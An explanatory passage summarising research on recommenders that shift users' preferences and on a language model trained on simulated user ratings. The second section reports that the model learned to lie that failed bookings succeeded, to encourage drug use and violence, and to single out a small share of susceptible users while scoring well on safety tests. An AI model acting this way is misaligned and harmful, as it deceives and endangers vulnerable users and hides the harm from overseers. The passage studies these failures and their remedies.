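A recommender system can raise engagement by changing what people like, as well as by showing them what they already like. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, propose estimating such changes before a recommender is deployed. They train a neural network on records of what users saw and chose. The network predicts each user's next preferences, and a fixed formula turns these into the probability that the user will choose each item. The network can then simulate, step by step, how preferences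 would develop under the new recommender.

The experiment used simulated users because nobody can observe real preferences directly. Preferences were directions on a circle, and users chose more predictably when their preferences were near certain points, so a recommender gained by moving preferences toward those points. The network learned from 7,500 sequences of ten choices each. Its predictions were nearly as good as those of a method that was given the actual rules governing the users' behavior.

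To judge a shift, Carroll and colleagues ask how much users would have enjoyed the same recommendations with other preferences. One comparison uses the preferences a user started with. The other uses the preferences the user would have developed with a recommender that shows random items, which the paper calls natural shifts. The penalised recommenders maximise the sum of all three scores:

| Recommender | Current preferences | Initial preferences | Natural preferences | Sum |
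|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short-term | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Long-term | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Short-term, penalised | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Long-term, penalised | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

The unpenalised long-term recommender achieved the highest engagement by changing users' preferences so much that, with their original preferences, they would have got nothing from its recommendations. The penalty largely prevented this but reduced engagement by 30%, from 7.49 to 5.28. Carroll and colleagues call this loss slight, but few companies would accept it voluntarily. The penalised recommenders' higher sum is unsurprising, since they were trained to maximise it.

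These recommenders trained on the true simulated users. When Carroll and colleagues trained on the learned model instead, its estimated sum for the unpenalised long-term recommender was 7.17, more than double the true 3.36. For the penalised one, the estimate of 15.15 was close to the true 15.52. The model therefore ranked the two correctly but greatly overestimated the sum for the one that manipulated users. A company that compared such estimates with an absolute safety threshold could approve a harmful system.

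### Language models trained on user feedback

A policy can learn to exploit people's reactions even if nobody builds a response model. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model, on conversations with users played by other language models. These simulated users rated its answers thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and each round of training made well-rated answers more likely. The conversations started from about 128,000 situations of four kinds: therapy-like talks, bookings, advice on risky decisions and political questions.

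The original model behaved well in almost all of these situations, apart from some of its advice. Within a few rounds, it learned to behave harmfully wherever that earned better ratings. When a booking failed, it claimed success or tried to talk the user out of the trip. It encouraged users who wanted to take drugs or commit violence, and left out the risks when an undecided user asked for advice.

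Every user in these tests rewarded such answers, which is unrealistic, so Williams and colleagues varied the share of susceptible users in the therapy-like conversations. Even when only 2% were susceptible, the model learned to recognise them and encouraged their harmful plans, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. This behaviour is hard to see in averages. If the model harmed all of that 2% and nobody else, a random check of 100 conversations would find no cases 13% of the time, and typically only two or three otherwise. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language often showed no deterioration either.

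Two remedies worked poorly. Mixing ordinary safety training into each round barely reduced the harm but improved the model's scores on safety tests. Filtering problematic conversations out of the training data with another language model helped more but sometimes led to subtler manipulation.

The simulated users were probably easier to target than real users would be, because their descriptions hinted that they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot. Their ratings were also a language model's estimates of human behaviour. But real users reveal a lot about themselves over many conversations, and the result requires only that a few of them reward bad advice.

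### Which changes to penalise

The argument for a penalty is that without one, the objective never counts a change in people against the policy. Carroll and colleagues accept that their comparisons are crude, but argue that any reasonable penalty is better than none. A penalty can also be calculated before deployment, in time to prevent harm.

It is difficult to choose the baseline from which to measure change. If a college penalised every departure from the scores applicants would have had without its rule, it would discourage them from studying. Carroll and colleagues likewise don't want a recommender that tries to keep preferences fixed, since people's tastes change anyway. This is why they add the random recommender. But random recommendations reflect whatever is in the catalogue, so they aren't neutral. If most of a platform's videos are about one political view, "natural" preferences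 will drift towards it.

The random baseline is also a prediction about a policy that the company probably never used, so it depends on the response model. The company could measure the baseline by showing random items to a small group of users. Those users would get worse service, and the comparison would fail if they talked to users of the normal system.

Penalising some harms requires no baseline. The drug company's exaggeration is the gap between its forecast and the actual cure rate, both of which are observable. In the single-period example, making forecast errors count ten times as much reduces the best exaggeration from 2.7 to 0.25 percentage points. Lies about bookings are just as easy to define, although someone has to check whether each booking exists.

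In therapy-like conversations there is no such fact to check, and the choice of baseline can reverse the result. In the simulations by Williams and colleagues, users in these conversations begin with a strong wish to do something harmful. If preference shift is measured from their initial preferences, a chatbot that talks them out of it causes a shift, while one that encourages them does not.
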